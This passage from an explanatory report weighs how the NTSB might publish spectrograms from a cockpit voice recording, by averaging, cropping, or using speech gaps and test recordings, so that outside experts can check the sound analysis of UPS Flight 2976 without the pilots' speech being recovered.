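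| A quarter of the width and height | 40 milliseconds | 40 Hz | 150,000 | 0.31 |
| Cropped to 6,200–6,500 Hz | 10 milliseconds | 10 Hz | 90,000 | 0.19 |
| Averaged over each second | 1 second | 10 Hz | 24,000 | 0.05 |

Lowering the resolution of a published spectrogram is a poor safeguard, because it spoils the measurement at about the same rate as the speech. Halving the width and height removes three quarters of the values but still leaves more than one for every sample of audio. At a quarter of the original width and height, the image has too few values to determine the sound exactly. A listener might still follow the words in a reconstruction, because each column covers 40 milliseconds, which is short enough to track syllables and many consonants. At that size, an expert can place the ringing only to within 40 Hz. Shrinking the image evenly until each column covers a safer 300 milliseconds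 would also make each row 300 Hz high, which is too coarse to help identify a tone.

Averaging the plot over time, for example to one column per second, combines several syllables in each column, so the words are lost. A reader could still tell roughly which seconds contained talking and how loud it was, and might guess who was speaking from the average pitch. A constant tone survives averaging and stands out more clearly, because random noise evens out. An expert could therefore still check the frequency of the ringing, compare the two tones and search the rest of the plot for other steady sounds.

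The averages must come from separate blocks of time. A moving average, updated every 10 milliseconds, looks equally blurred but gives much more away. Let m(t) be the strength of one frequency in column t, and let A(t) be its average over the latest N columns:

A(t) = [m(t) + m(t − 1) + … + m(t − N + 1)] / N

Subtracting the previous average leaves only the column that has just entered and the one that has just dropped out:

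A(t) − A(t − 1) = [m(t) − m(t − N)] / N

Anyone who knows the first N columns, perhaps because nobody was speaking yet, can use this equation to calculate each later column in turn. With 100 columns in each average, this also multiplies rounding errors by 100, so it would work badly on the colours of an ordinary image but could work on a table of precise figures. If the agency publishes one average for each separate second, no equation can recover the 100 columns that went into it.

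A specialist could make a similar mistake by using one-second frames instead of one-second averages. The plot would look smeared in time, but if a new frame began every 10 milliseconds, consecutive frames would overlap by 99%. The 1984 Griffin-Lim method uses such overlap to recover missing phase, so speech might be recoverable from the image even if nobody could see it there.

In separate averages, a click that lasts a few milliseconds almost vanishes, and the whine of an engine slowing down spreads across many rows. A one-second block also wouldn't show exactly when the ringing started (17:13:05.5), although the agency could give that time in the text.

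Cropping the image to a narrow band around a sound hides speech better at some frequencies than at others. A strip around 6.35 kilohertz is above the range that telephones traditionally carried. It would show the hiss of an "s" and something of the rhythm of speech, but hardly enough to recover words. The tone at 2.1 kilohertz is in the middle of the speech range. In listening tests, people have understood many everyday sentences through a band a few hundred hertz wide near that frequency, though far fewer when the filter removed everything outside the band. A strip 50 Hz wide would be much safer there than one 500 Hz wide.

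The seven filtered spectrograms in the NTSB's study of Flight 587 are in effect cropped images. They suited a search for low-frequency vibration, but cropping removes the evidence above and below each strip. Someone who saw only the strip around 6.35 kilohertz would miss the second tone. If the agency published many strips to make up for this, together they could cover most of the speech range.

Cropping and shrinking can also fail because word processors and PDF editors often hide the cropped part of an image without deleting it, and may keep a shrunken picture at full size. The specialist should calculate a new image from the reduced data, then extract it from the finished PDF and test whether speech can be recovered from that copy.

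### Using moments without speech, or test recordings

The NTSB could also publish images in full detail, but only for gaps in the conversation. In principle, these would contain no speech to recover. Experts could see every frequency and look for related tones that a cropped strip would hide. A short gap is often enough, because tones about 5 Hz apart can be distinguished in 0.2 seconds of sound.

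On Flight 2976, suitable gaps may have been few and very short, and they would not show how the ringing changed while somebody was talking. The specialist would have to leave a margin on each side of a gap, since a frame that begins in silence can run into the next word. The main danger is that a computed image can make visible a whisper or faint radio call that the transcript group did not hear, so the transcript alone does not reliably show where speech stops.

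Publishing only test recordings is safest for the accident crew, because their voices aren't on them. The agency could release recordings like the MD-11 tests in the UPS study as ordinary audio if everyone who spoke on them agreed. Manufacturers, mechanics and other investigators could use them as a reference library for later accidents.

Test recordings alone do not let outsiders check the investigators' conclusion. They show what an alarm sounds like, but nobody can compare it with the sound from the crash unless the agency also publishes measurements of that sound. The main risk of a leak is a filing mistake, because investigators normally put the test plot beside the accident plot, and somebody preparing the exhibit could include the wrong one.

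For a steady tone, the best combination to publish is probably a precise table, an image of separate one-second averages, and the full test recordings. Experts could use the table to check the identification and the averages to look for tones the investigators missed. Together, these materials would reveal very little of what the crew said.

### The cost of withholding and the pilots' interest

Withholding the detailed image makes it harder for outsiders to test how investigators identified a sound. The parties to an investigation are less affected, because they may be able to take part in the sound study. But Boeing and UPS have a stake in the outcome of the Flight 2976 case, unlike an independent acoustics expert or a retired mechanic who might recognize the ringing immediately.

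This loss is real but easy to overstate. The people known to have used the UPS image in May did so to recover the pilots' voices, and none is known to have identified the ringing. Much of the important evidence about the crash also doesn't involve sound. In July the Associated Press' *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026) reported that UPS had not required the inspections needed to find the problem, although Boeing had recommended them years earlier. Readers can examine UPS's inspection requirements through maintenance records and testimony, without a spectrogram.

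In November 2026, NTSB official Warren Randolph told business aviation operators in the Washington area that the agency needed to share data, according to AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026). A blanket ban on sound studies would fit poorly with that aim, since most of what they contain can be expressed as measurements.

The case for protecting pilots' privacy is getting stronger. In 2024 Congress required 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new and existing aircraft that must carry both a voice recorder and a flight data recorder, the NTSB said at the time. These will store more than 12 times as much of a crew's conversation as two-hour recorders, often from several flights. The agency wanted the change because audio had been overwritten in a series of investigations, including that of the Alaska Airlines flight that lost a door plug in January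 2024. The same law, the FAA Reauthorization Act, also requires the NTSB to put all docket records online, which increases the number of files in which a trace of the recorded speech might appear.

A sound study usually covers only the moments around an unexplained noise, so a leaked spectrogram would not expose 25 hours of conversation. But for pilots who accept the microphone on condition of privacy, that is little better than a leak of the recording itself. There is no evidence yet that the UPS clips changed how pilots behave in the cockpit. Such a change would be hard for the NTSB to detect, because recordings don't show what a crew chose not to say.

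For steady tones, then, the agency can protect the crew with little loss to outside experts. Brief sounds are harder because investigators may need to know whether a click came from a particular switch, and the answer can depend on a few milliseconds of detail. If somebody was talking at that moment, an image sharp enough to check the click may also contain part of a word. The NTSB could have an independent specialist examine the original under a nondisclosure agreement and publish the findings in the docket. It has used outside scientists to analyse speech before. Readers would still have to trust the specialist's account of the recording, but the specialist would not work for the agency or for a company with a stake in the investigation.
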